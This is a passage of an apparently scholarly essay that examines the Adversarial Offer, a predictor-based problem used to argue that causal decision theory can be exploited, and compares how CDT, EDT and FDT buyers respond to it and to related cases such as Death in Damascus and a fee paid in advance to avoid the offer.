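Suppose he thinks she probably expected box 1, with p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.2 and p0 = 0.1. Then his expected gain is 0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10 from buying box 1 and 0.8 × $3 − $1 = $1.40 from buying box 2, so he buys box 2. Once he has paid, his purchase is evidence about the forecast. He now thinks the box he bought is empty with probability 0.75, and he agrees with the seller about what it is worth. He could have foreseen this before paying, but a CDT buyer ignores it when choosing because his purchase can't change what the seller did yesterday.

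A causalist can point out that when the seller correctly predicts a refusal, she fills both boxes, so the buyer who declines passes up a $2 profit. But nobody can reliably collect that profit, because the seller leaves a box empty when she predicts the buyer will take it.

The seller can profit with any accuracy above one half, even if she is right less than three times in four. If she is right with probability r and the prize is $M, she profits on average when (1 − r) × M is less than the $1 price of a box. A CDT buyer is sure to find some box attractive when M/2 is more than 1. The prize must therefore be above $2 and below $1/(1 − r), which is possible whenever r is above one half. At 55 percent accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, she expects to gain 5.5 cents, while the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes.

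Other writers independently devised similar cases. In Armstrong's version, a player says "zero", says "one" or leaves, while a predictor guesses the answer. If the guess is correct, the player loses 1 unit and another round starts. If it is wrong, the player gains 3 units and the game ends. Whatever the player believes about the guess, at least one of the two answers has a 50% or greater chance of differing from it. A CDT player values that answer at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit or more, and so would keep playing even with overwhelming evidence that the predictor is always right.

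Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* reuses the $40 envelope and the two boxes from Spencer and Wells. The agent in that example only misses a gain, but an agent who already owned the envelope would in effect be paying $40 for a box. Like Oesterheld and Conitzer, Spencer adds an earlier stage at which the agent can give up money to avoid the choice.

### What an FDT buyer does

An FDT buyer asks what would follow if his decision function returned "box 1". The seller's forecast would vary with that output, so box 1 would be full with probability 0.25, and buying it would be worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Buying box 2 is worth the same and declining is worth $0, so he declines. An EDT buyer reaches the same figures by treating his purchase as evidence about the forecast.

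The answer changes if the buyer has a fair coin whose outcome the seller can't predict and she fills the boxes by the same rule as before. If he lets the coin pick a box, her prediction of which box he takes is right only half the time. His expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, or more if she expected him to decline and filled both boxes. FDT and EDT buyers both toss the coin and make money on average. Tossing the coin also causally dominates declining, because it is better in every column of the table.

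A sensible seller would change her rule, perhaps by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss. This could work because the decision to use a coin can be as predictable as any other decision. If she predicts tosses correctly 75 percent of the time, tossing is worth at most 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, even if both boxes are full the rest of the time. An FDT buyer would therefore decline again.

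This reasoning assumes that the forecast depends on the buyer's decision function. Soares and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because its eye color does not depend on its decision. If the seller in the Adversarial Offer predicted from a trait like eye color, an FDT buyer would hold her forecast fixed, as a CDT buyer does, and would value at least one box at $0.50 or more. An EDT buyer who trusted her record would still decline.

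The FDT buyer might do well against such a seller. If he knows which box blue-eyed people usually take, he can buy the other one. But if he knows only that her method works on people like him, he loses money in the same way as a CDT buyer. FDT therefore protects him only if the forecast depends on his decision function and he recognizes that it does. Soares and Levinstein interpret this dependence broadly elsewhere. They say that a forecast depends on the agent's decision even if the forecaster merely looks up the agent's future location in a reliable appointment book. The entry would presumably have been different if the agent had decided differently, while the agent's eye color would not.

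### Is the buyer predictable enough?

A causal decision theorist could avoid the problem by showing that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough to set it up. Neal's analysis of unstable choices suggests such an argument. Neal imagines an agent with a display of its current choice, a button that switches the choice, and a timer that will stop at an unknown moment during the last ten minutes. Whenever the agent leans towards one option, it expects that the predictor foresaw this, which makes the other option look better, so it presses the button. The same reasoning soon makes it want to switch back.

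The choice on display when the timer stops is then effectively random, because it depends on small details of timing that a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change. Neal argues that only a simulation of the whole person could predict the choice with even 80 percent accuracy, and that forbidding the agent to randomize therefore amounts to forbidding it to use CDT. He developed the argument for a different, two-stage problem related to Newcomb's, and leaves open whether it also rules out the Adversarial Offer.

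Since the seller can adjust the prize, the buyer is safe only if the seller can't predict the buyer's choice better than chance. People are rarely that unpredictable, even when they try to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost, or about 62 percent of the rounds that weren't ties. A seller who guessed boxes equally well could make money on average with any prize between $2 and about $2.61.

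A buyer can also be a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. She can run a copy to see which box it takes, however complicated its deliberation. If an outside timer cuts the deliberation short, the program is unpredictable only if the timer is. A causalist who insists that CDT agents are unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that conclusion unsatisfactory, and it is a serious drawback for a theory meant to tell any agent how to choose.

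Someone might instead accept that the Adversarial Offer is possible but deny that it matters, arguing that CDT was not meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists themselves use to show how their theory differs from others. They add that even if CDT was never meant for predictable agents, such agents still need some theory to follow.

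### Giving the buyer a coin

An unpredictable coin doesn't necessarily solve the buyer's problem, because CDT gives him no positive reason to use it. He values the toss at the average of his values for the two boxes, which can't exceed the larger of the two. He is willing to toss only when he thinks both boxes are equally good. Even then he may settle the tie another way, such as by always taking the box that comes first alphabetically, and a seller who knows his habit will profit from it.

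The seller can also prevent the tie. If she always adds an extra cent to box 1, a buyer who thought the boxes equally likely to hold the $3 would now prefer box 1. Some CDT buyers will still toss the coin, because they happen to be indifferent and like to randomize when they are. For these buyers, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the seller empty the boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin or detects that he is choosing at random in his head. Tossing now causes him to get an empty box, so he values tossing at about −$1 and rules it out. That leaves the original three options, and he buys a box at an expected loss.

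Watching the buyer's brain for signs of randomness is hardly more far-fetched than forecasting his choice. The seller could also act on a forecast alone and leave both boxes empty when she expects a toss. The buyer may then suspect that she expected a toss and decline because the boxes are probably empty, but she can compensate by raising the prize. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both boxes are empty. He must still give one of them at least a 25 percent chance of being full, so with a $6 prize he expects to gain at least 0.25 × $6 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. If the seller is right 90 percent of the time about buyers who pick a box without tossing, she expects to gain $1 − 0.1 × $6 = $0.40 from each of them.

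### Acts that still look best once chosen

Some causal decision theorists also require that an agent choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still has the best causal consequences once the agent is sure of choosing it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem because it causally dominates one-boxing.

In the Adversarial Offer, none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure he will take one box thinks it is probably empty and prefers the other. If he is sure he will decline, he thinks both boxes are probably full and prefers to buy. If he can also choose a box by tossing a fair coin that the seller can't predict, tossing is ratifiable and he makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, tossing isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer who is sure he will toss would rather keep his dollar.

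A more developed version of the idea, often called deliberational CDT, describes how an agent's beliefs should change while it decides. The philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out the model in 1990, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later applied it to unstable choices. The agent calculates the value of each option, becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the best one, and revises its beliefs about the world accordingly. It repeats these steps until its beliefs stop changing. Arntzenius and Joyce think that an agent shouldn't act before then, because its own leanings are relevant evidence that is freely available to it.

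Soares and Levinstein illustrate the process with Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper that resembles the Olympus case without the mountain. The agent values its life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus for nothing or flee to Aleppo for $1. Death, again a perfect predictor, has already settled on one of the two cities. Let p be the agent's probability that Death is in Damascus, which equals its probability that it will stay. Then

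CDT value of staying = $1,000 × (1 − p)

CDT value of fleeing = $1,000 × p − $1

Suppose the agent is at first 90 percent sure that it will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so the agent becomes more inclined to flee. But this makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, which lowers the value of fleeing. The process ends when the agent is 50.05 percent sure that it will stay, because both options are then worth $499.50.

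Deliberational causalists disagree about what the agent should do next. Joyce says that it may do either. Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what the agent should believe about its act, not which act is rational. In an earlier version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein argue that the agent should let something like a mental coin decide, with odds that match its final beliefs, since otherwise those beliefs would be wrong about how it tends to behave. Death has foreseen whatever the agent does, and the agent sometimes spends a dollar to travel to the city where it is certain to die. An FDT agent regards both cities as fatal and stays, because staying is free.

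### A coin for sale

Ahmed added a merchant to this story in 2014. In Soares and Levinstein's version, fleeing is now free, and the merchant sells a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin but not how it will land. An agent that buys the coin and uses it to choose a city has a 50 percent chance of survival, while one that chooses without it is certain to die.

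Deliberational CDT nevertheless recommends against buying the coin. Wherever Death is, the coin sends the agent to the other city half the time, so its value is 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. The CDT values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more. An FDT agent also values the coin at $499, but it values each city at $0, so it buys the coin. A CDT agent may value a city at $500 before it acts, even though it is certain that whichever city it picks will turn out to be worth nothing.

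The same thing happens when a buyer deliberates in this way about the Adversarial Offer. As long as he gives declining any weight, at least one box looks better than declining, so the weight on declining falls to zero. He ends up evenly torn between the boxes, each of which he values at $0.50 or more. He has now considered all the evidence in his own leanings, but he still buys a box, and he loses 25 cents on average if the seller can foresee how he will break the tie.

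Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends the CDT agent who turns down the merchant's coin. Lu argues that if deliberation leaves the agent evenly torn, the agent already serves as a randomizer, and it would be foolish to pay for another one. The agent could also toss the dollar it would have paid the merchant. If the setup forbids all this, it needs an explanation of how Death can foresee an act that looks random to the agent itself.

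Lu considers two ways Death might predict the agent's choice. Death might study the agent's past, but past behavior is a poor guide to what someone will do after meeting Death for the first time. Death might instead simulate the agent's reasoning, but Lu thinks the simulation would reach the same even balance and go no further. The second objection is weak. Something has to break the tie, and if it is a habit, a twitch or a line of code, a sufficiently detailed simulation can include it, even if the agent doesn't know how the tie will break.

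Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks. Each goalkeeper has saved 99 percent of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that will randomize the direction of the kick but leave a small scar. One goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment, so the gadget deprives him of information he needs, and CDT recommends using it. The other goalkeeper decides which way to dive as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget against him would scar the kicker with no benefit. On this view, people want to buy the merchant's coin because they imagine that Death is still watching, when he stopped watching long ago.

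The comparison shows how easily people assume an ordinary causal influence without noticing, but it also invites the opposite conclusion. If the second goalkeeper really saves 99 percent of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, then kickers without the gadget score once in a hundred attempts and kickers with it score half the time. Lu's verdict feels right mainly because it's hard to believe in such a goalkeeper. Lu suggests that Death's record deserves the same doubt, but also accepts that CDT agents will do badly if the case is genuine. Lu attributes this to their bad circumstances, but those circumstances included the chance to buy the coin.

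Another defense questions whether the forecast is beyond the agent's causal influence. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* distinguishes a "temporal" form of CDT, which treats causes as physical processes ordered in time, from a "structural" form based on causal graphs like Pearl's. The paper presents an adversary who tricks the temporal version into poor choices, and proposes a rule for the direction of the graph's arrows that lets the structural version avoid them. Someone who accepts this can keep the name CDT, but gives up the idea that a choice made today can't influence a forecast made yesterday, which led the buyer to ignore his purchase as evidence.

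### Staying undecided

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the assumption that CDT tells the buyer to act on the beliefs he had before deliberating. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option is acceptable only if it still has the highest expected value at the moment of choice. The buyer therefore can't rationally settle on box 1, box 2 or neither, and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer gets a full box about half the time and makes a profit, while an EDT buyer without a coin to flip declines and makes nothing.

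This is a good reply to a seller who can predict decisions but not how ties will break. *Dicing with death*, another post on Schwarz's blog, calculates how much this difference matters. In the post, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the merchant's coin costs a small fee, d. The scores below are averages, and the post at first assumes that a CDT agent stays undecided between the two cities.

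| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in the first two rows and worse only in the third, which is the situation Ahmed had in mind. The post argues that no decision or state of indecision is stable there. An undecided agent knows that Death has foreseen how its indecision will end, so it expects to die, and going straight to either city looks better than remaining undecided. But if it leans towards one city, the other looks better, and if it is sure it will buy the coin, it would rather save the fee.

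The post suggests that decision theory may give no verdict in such a case. It supports this with a version in which using the coin means losing both arms. An agent that was sure it would use the coin would expect Death's location to be unrelated to where the coin sends it, so going straight to Aleppo would seem to offer a fair chance of survival with its arms intact. Perhaps people favor the coin only because they assume some option must be rational and the others are clearly bad. Soares and Levinstein dismiss the idea that CDT gives no verdict in unstable cases, because CDT would then no longer be a general theory of rational choice.

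Schwarz agrees that the buyer has no stable choice if the seller of the Adversarial Offer can foresee how indecision ends. He finds it intuitive that declining is then better than buying. *Dicing with death* hints at ranking unstable states by how well an agent in each can expect to do, a rule that would support this intuition. Under this rule, the coin is the best option against Death. Against the seller, declining is worth $0 and predictable buying is worth −$0.25.

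These are the same figures that FDT and EDT buyers use. A causalist could adopt them without becoming a one-boxer, because the extra rule would apply only when no choice is stable, and two-boxing is stable. But the causalist would then have to explain why the expected winnings of people who make a certain choice are a good guide in the Adversarial Offer but irrelevant in Newcomb's problem.

### Imprecise probabilities

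Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about changing how the buyer represents his uncertainty. He may have no good reason to settle on one set of probabilities for the forecast. Like an infra-Bayesian agent, he could instead consider several sets, including one that makes box 1 probably empty and one that makes box 2 probably empty, and judge each option by its worst case among them.

Suppose each box has only a 25 percent chance of being full under the set of probabilities least favorable to it. Then each box is worth −$0.25 by this standard, and the buyer declines. The same agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under every set of probabilities. This version of CDT keeps the principle of causal dominance and avoids the loss. If the buyer has an unpredictable coin and the seller does not punish its use, the buyer tosses it, because the toss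 is worth at least $0.50 under every set.

This requires giving up a principle that many find attractive, that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets. The boxes are roughly such a pair, because whenever one is empty the other is full. An agent with a single set of probabilities has to consider at least one of them worth buying, and the seller relies on this. Defenders of imprecise probabilities already reject the principle for other reasons, so they may not mind giving it up.

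The buyer's safety depends on how uncertain he is. At a prize of $3, he declines only if, for each box, some set of probabilities he takes seriously gives it less than a one-in-three chance of being full. If his sets all put the chance for each box between 45 and 55 percent, the worst case is 0.45 × $3 − $1 = $0.35, and he buys. The rule doesn't fix how wide the range should be. He could choose it to match the seller's accuracy, but then he would be taking into account the correlation between his choice and her forecast, which under CDT he is supposed to disregard.

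### Aversion to risk

Declining is also the only safe option in the Adversarial Offer. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) uses this feature to defend CDT in Spencer and Wells's problem with the $40 envelope. The paper relies on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent may give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The agent starts with the value of an option's worst result. For each possible improvement, it adds the size of the improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-neutral agent has r(p) = p, and a risk-averse one might have r(p) = p².

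If an agent of the second kind thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and a 25 percent chance for each box, it values each box at $31.25 and takes the $40. If it also deliberates as Skyrms described, and the predictor is 90 percent accurate, it ends up indifferent among all three options but about 85 percent confident that it will take the envelope.

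Solomon doesn't insist that such caution is rational. Causalists who think it is can adopt Buchak's theory, and those who don't can explain the envelope's appeal as a familiar mistake. Solomon adds that anyone who says every agent, however tolerant of risk, should take the envelope must be relying on the correlation between choice and forecast, which causalists don't accept as a reason for choosing.

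Solomon's defense works less well against Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. A buyer with r(p) = p² values a box at −$1 + $3 × q², where q is his probability that it is full. If he thinks each box has an even chance of being full, this is −$0.25 and he declines. But as he becomes more confident that he will decline, it becomes more likely that the seller filled both boxes, and buying looks better again. If the seller is 75 percent accurate and her errors are split evenly between the other two options, his deliberation stops when he is about 95 percent confident that he will buy. Stronger risk aversion would make him more cautious, but r(p) = p² does little to protect him.

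A better predictor can also afford a larger prize. If the prize is $5, this buyer values at least one box at $0.25 or more even before he deliberates, because −$1 + $5 × 0.5² = $0.25. A seller who is right 90 percent of the time then expects to make $0.50. In general, she can find a profitable prize whenever her error rate is lower than r(1/2), the weight the buyer gives to an even chance.

Risk aversion also seems to be the wrong explanation for why buying is a mistake. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer is risk-neutral, and the objection to his purchase is that he loses money on average. A thousand such buyers would together lose about $250, and someone who cared only about the total would still want them to stop.

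Caution does not help against Death either, as Solomon admits. The worst outcome is death with or without the coin, and a CDT agent that is evenly torn between the cities gives each option the same chance of avoiding it. Solomon suggests that indifference may even be reasonable if the coin is free. If Death is waiting where the agent was about to go, the coin raises the agent's chance of survival from 0 to 1/2, and if he is in the other city, the coin lowers it from 1 to 1/2. Solomon treats these two situations as equally likely, but that is true only if the agent ignores what its own choice reveals, because an accurate Death is almost always waiting where an agent without the coin was about to go.

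## A fee to avoid tomorrow's offer

A CDT buyer in the Adversarial Offer expects a profit when he hands over his dollar, so a causalist can reply that the buyer loses money only by his critics' calculation. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this by adding a second decision, in which the buyer gives up money for certain because he himself expects to lose.

Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra decision before the sale, because letting the buyer return the box afterward wouldn't extract money from a buyer who knows the rules. Once he has bought the box, he thinks it has a 25 percent chance of holding $3, so it is worth $0.75 to him. If the seller then offers to refund his dollar for a 10-cent fee, he accepts and ends up 10 cents poorer. But a buyer who foresees this knows that buying a box would cost him 10 cents, so he doesn't buy one.

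The seller makes her forecast and fills the boxes on Sunday, and she will sell them on Tuesday on the same terms as before. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict his answer to this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. He knows all of this. If he refuses on both days, he keeps all his money.

### Why the buyer pays

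A naive CDT buyer with foresight starts from Tuesday. He knows that he will then value at least one box at $0.50 or more and will buy it. He may not know which box it will be, but he knows that the seller has probably foreseen it. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to have expected box 1 or box 2. If she expected box 1, there is a 75 percent chance that he will buy it and lose his dollar, and a 25 percent chance that he will buy box 2 and gain $2:

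0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

The figure is the same if she expected box 2. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 if he refuses Monday's offer and $0.20 if he accepts it, so he pays.

This is a proper causal calculation. The buyer holds Sunday's forecast fixed, since nothing he does on Monday can change it. On Monday he isn't yet choosing what to buy on Tuesday, so he predicts that purchase using everything he knows about how it correlates with the forecast. On Tuesday the purchase becomes his present act, and under CDT he must then ignore that correlation. A causalist can't dismiss the expected loss as a product of EDT's arithmetic, because the CDT buyer calculates it himself on Monday.

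A myopic buyer would refuse to pay the 20-cent fee. He would then buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, though a quarter of the time he would come out $2 ahead. The buyer with foresight accepts a certain loss of 20 cents instead, which saves him 5 cents on average, so the seller would prefer him to refuse. A seller who predicts more accurately can charge a higher fee. If she is right with probability r, the buyer expects to lose $1 − (1 − r) × $3 on Tuesday, and he will pay any fee below that. At 90 percent accuracy the limit is 70 cents.

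Switching to EDT for Monday alone doesn't help. An EDT agent who knows he will use CDT on Tuesday also expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays the fee too. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the seller can exploit the agent on Monday because he expects to buy on Tuesday, not because he uses CDT on Monday.

Spencer reaches the same diagnosis with a different example. An agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35. In Room 2 she chooses between an envelope containing $40 and two boxes whose contents were set by a hostile predictor. A CDT agent knows that in Room 2 she would take a box, and that it would very probably be empty. If the predictor is almost perfect, Room 2 is worth about $0 to her. With a much less reliable predictor, it is worth $26 in Spencer's calculation, which is still less than $35. She therefore chooses Room 1, although she could have taken the $40 envelope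 in Room 2.

Spencer argues that if one decision includes an option sure to yield a given sum, and every option in another yields less, a rational agent always prefers to face the first. Paying Monday's fee violates this principle too, because Tuesday's sale includes an option that costs nothing. Spencer blames the agent's habit of choosing badly, not her choice of Room 1. Someone with a brain lesion that makes him pick terrible options would be wise to avoid being offered them, and a CDT agent who knows her own habits is in a similar position. A perfectly rational agent would never need protection from her own choices.

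A causalist might still dispute what refusing on Monday is worth. Some versions of CDT evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it, and an editor pointed out to Spencer that such a supposition could leave the later choice evenly split, whatever the forecast. Applied to the buyer, this means that in the possibilities where he actually pays the fee, he would have had an even chance of a full box if he had refused, so refusing looks worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. In the possibilities where he actually refuses, the figure is still −$0.25. If c is his probability of refusing, then

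value of refusing = $0.50 − $0.75 × c

This equals −$0.20 when c is about 0.93. A buyer whose confidence that he will refuse is higher than this would rather pay, and one whose confidence is lower would rather refuse. Deliberation therefore leaves him indifferent between the two, and he may still pay.

### Refusing on both days

An FDT buyer can compare complete policies for the two days. He values each box at −$0.25, as before.

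| Policy | Value to an FDT buyer |
|---|---|
| Pay on Monday | −$0.20 |
| Refuse on Monday, buy box 1 on Tuesday | −$0.25 |
| Refuse on Monday, buy box 2 on Tuesday | −$0.25 |
| Refuse on both days | $0 |

He refuses both the fee and the boxes. He would do the same if he decided one day at a time, because on Monday he would foresee that he won't buy a box on Tuesday, and so would have no reason to pay the fee. An EDT buyer who expects to keep using EDT also refuses both.

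According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a CDT agent often has to accept a penalty to reduce its own options, while an FDT agent facing an accurate predictor avoids the penalty because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. Monday's fee is unusual even among such penalties. People usually pay to bind themselves because somebody else will then trust them or treat them better. Here the seller has already filled the boxes, so the 20 cents only protects the buyer from his own later choice.

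### Following the policy one would have committed to

The trouble arises because the buyer's preferences on Monday conflict with his preferences on Tuesday, so a causalist might try to remove the conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT they call policy-CDT, in which the buyer does on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday if he could have. He then evaluates the same four policies as the FDT buyer. Refusing twice is better than paying, whatever the forecast, so he never pays the fee.

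However, the buyer doesn't refuse both the fee and the boxes. The seller made her forecast on Sunday, so a commitment on Monday comes too late to influence it, and by causal reasoning on Monday, at least one policy of buying a box has an expected value of $0.50 or more. Policy-CDT therefore turns down the fee and buys a box. The buyer avoids a certain loss of 20 cents but takes on the expected loss of 25 cents that the fee would have prevented. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that policy-CDT changes nothing in the original Adversarial Offer, which involves only one decision.

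Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, develop a form of CDT that gives this result without mentioning commitments. When evaluating a course of action, their agent treats its later acts as interventions, just like its present one, so they carry no evidence about what a predictor has done. They prove that such an agent expects the same results whether it intervenes on its next act or on its whole policy. On Monday this agent would make the same mistake about the value of a later purchase as it will on Tuesday, so it too would decline the fee and buy a box.

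The buyer's favorite policy also stops being his favorite once he adopts it, because none of Tuesday's options is ratifiable. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz makes the same point about a related case, where a policy may have the highest causal expected value only as long as the agent believes he won't follow it.

An earlier commitment would work better. If the buyer could commit himself on Saturday, before the forecast, and the seller could detect this, the commitment would help cause the forecast. Committing to buy a box would then be worth −$0.25, and committing to buy nothing would be worth $0. So policy-CDT gives different advice depending on when the imagined commitment takes place, and its defenders need a principled way to choose that moment.

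Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the awkwardness of this with an example in which the relevant moment is just before the agent's first decision. On Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem, with a prediction based only on Friday's scan. Before Thursday's decision, a CDT agent would want to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would show up in the scan. Policy-CDT therefore takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the first decision would have been Saturday's, after the scan, and policy-CDT could have taken both boxes. Policy-CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on whether the agent had an earlier decision to make about a peppermint, even though the peppermint affects nothing.

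A causalist could avoid this by always going back to the same early point, such as the agent's birth. The advice would no longer depend on peppermints, but the agent would take one box in nearly every version of Newcomb's problem, and most causalists who modify CDT do so to keep two-boxing. Even then, the advice would not fully match FDT's. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent at any later moment would still want to commit to two-boxing.

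The other difficulty Oesterheld and Conitzer raise is that different people may make the two decisions. Suppose the buyer's wife answers Monday's offer. The couple share a bank account and all their beliefs, and both follow CDT. She expects him to buy a box on Tuesday, so she pays the 20 cents. The household loses the money exactly as before, but it is unclear what policy-CDT recommends, because neither spouse makes both decisions. A policy could cover two people's choices, but then the theory would need a rule about whose choices belong together. FDT doesn't need such a rule here, because if both spouses follow FDT, she foresees that he will refuse the boxes and so refuses to pay the fee.

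Policy-CDT may also be hard to follow in practice. It resembles McClennen's resolute choice, and *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls psychological feasibility the fundamental problem with resolute choice. A person who has decided that a step is now a mistake may be unable to take it, even though it belonged to a good plan. This matters less if the agent is a program, since somebody can write it to follow its plans.

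Cooper and colleagues try to reconcile CDT with the best policy by supposing, as Neal also does, that the agent may be a simulation run by the predictor. If the agent assigns this a probability of 0.5 in Newcomb's problem, then under CDT the expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. They prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs of this kind make CDT permit the policy that looked best beforehand.

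The proof doesn't help the buyer, because he can't randomize. Cooper and colleagues let their agents randomize, and say that their version of CDT works poorly otherwise. Suppose the buyer is sure that he will refuse the boxes. If he is a simulation, buying one would gain him nothing, because the real buyer will refuse. If he is the real buyer, the boxes are probably full and he would rather buy one. Refusing is therefore still not ratifiable, even for a buyer who thinks he may be a simulation.

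### Is it irrational to change one's mind?

A causalist can deny that the agent's judgments on Monday and Tuesday ought to agree, instead of repairing CDT. CDT agents change their minds in Newcomb's problem too, and few decision theorists criticize them for it. Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. With the contract in force, one-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. If the predictor has not yet made her forecast, a CDT agent signs because it can still influence what goes into the box, and it expects to end up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. After the forecast it can no longer influence the contents, so it would not sign, and without a contract it takes both boxes.

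Oesterheld and Conitzer add that EDT agents also change their minds, so they can't fault CDT agents for doing so. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit itself to one-boxing, but it takes both boxes once it has seen what they contain.

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, makes a similar charge against EDT with a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. A guardian chooses between two closed boxes for an orphan, Oliver. One box always contains $10 more than the other, but both hold $100 more if a predictor expected the guardian to take the poorer box. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time, so EDT values the poorer box at $90 and the richer one at $20. Oliver can see inside the boxes and wants to tell the guardian what they hold. An EDT guardian knows that he would take the richer box after hearing this, so he will pay $60 of Oliver's money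 to keep Oliver quiet. Taking the poorer box would then be worth $30 after the payment, which is still more than $20.

The guardian's payment looks much like Monday's fee. He could have kept the $60, listened, and taken the poorer box anyway, but he knows that he wouldn't. An FDT guardian would take the poorer box after listening, and so keep the $60, if the forecast depended on what he would choose after listening. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that to act as one would have precommitted to acting, one must choose a policy rather than an act and stop conditioning on what one has observed. Many people will find the second requirement hard to accept when a child is pointing at the box with more money in it.

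Oesterheld and Conitzer think the change of mind in their own case is much harder to defend. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is made between the agent's two points of view, and after it the agent has no causal influence over the box. With transparent boxes, the agent sees the money between the two, and the guardian would likewise receive Oliver's report. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her forecast before either decision, the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes overnight, and he wants the same thing on both days. The only change is that Tuesday's choice is now in the present instead of the future.

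A principle of Gallow's shows how odd this is. If an agent may rationally decline an option when all the options are available at once, he may also decline it when he must first accept or reject it and only then choose among the others. The principle applies only if he is sure that he will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected. Suppose the seller let the buyer choose on Monday among paying 20 cents, buying either box, and doing nothing. He would never pay, because doing nothing is better whatever she predicted. CDT violates the principle because it requires him to pay when she splits the same options over two days.

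The best causalist answer is that the split changes what the buyer controls. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, an agent has direct control only over his present act. A person who evaluates a whole plan imagines control over his later choices that he doesn't have, so the plan he would pick may differ from the choices he should make one by one. The post applies this even when beliefs and desires stay the same and nothing relevant happens between the stages.

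This is a good defense of Monday's payment, which nearly everyone already accepts as sensible for somebody who is going to buy a box. It is a weaker defense of Tuesday's purchase, because the buyer then has full control over whether he buys and could refuse at no cost. Treating his later self as in effect another person doesn't help much either, since both selves want only to maximize the same bank balance.

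Another defense is that the fault lies in the buyer's inability to bind himself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne proposed this in 2004 for a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. Each piece is worth its size to her, up to 1 unit for the whole apple, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more never changes whether she accepts infinitely many, so she accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had eaten nothing. She does this whether she follows CDT or EDT. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number, so the three philosophers fault her situation and not her theory.

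Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a theory in this way. He compares the excuse with the reply that an agent facing Death could always toss a coin. Giving the agent a new ability changes the problem, and people who lack the ability still need advice. He also describes a traveler halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who is trying to avoid Death. Each step towards one city makes the traveler think Death is waiting there, so a CDT agent keeps turning round. The agent can foresee from the start that this will add four hours to a one-hour walk.

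Even if we accept the excuse, it applies only to the 20-cent fee. A CDT buyer who could bind himself on Monday would commit to buying a box, for the same reason that policy-CDT buys one, and would lose 25 cents on average.

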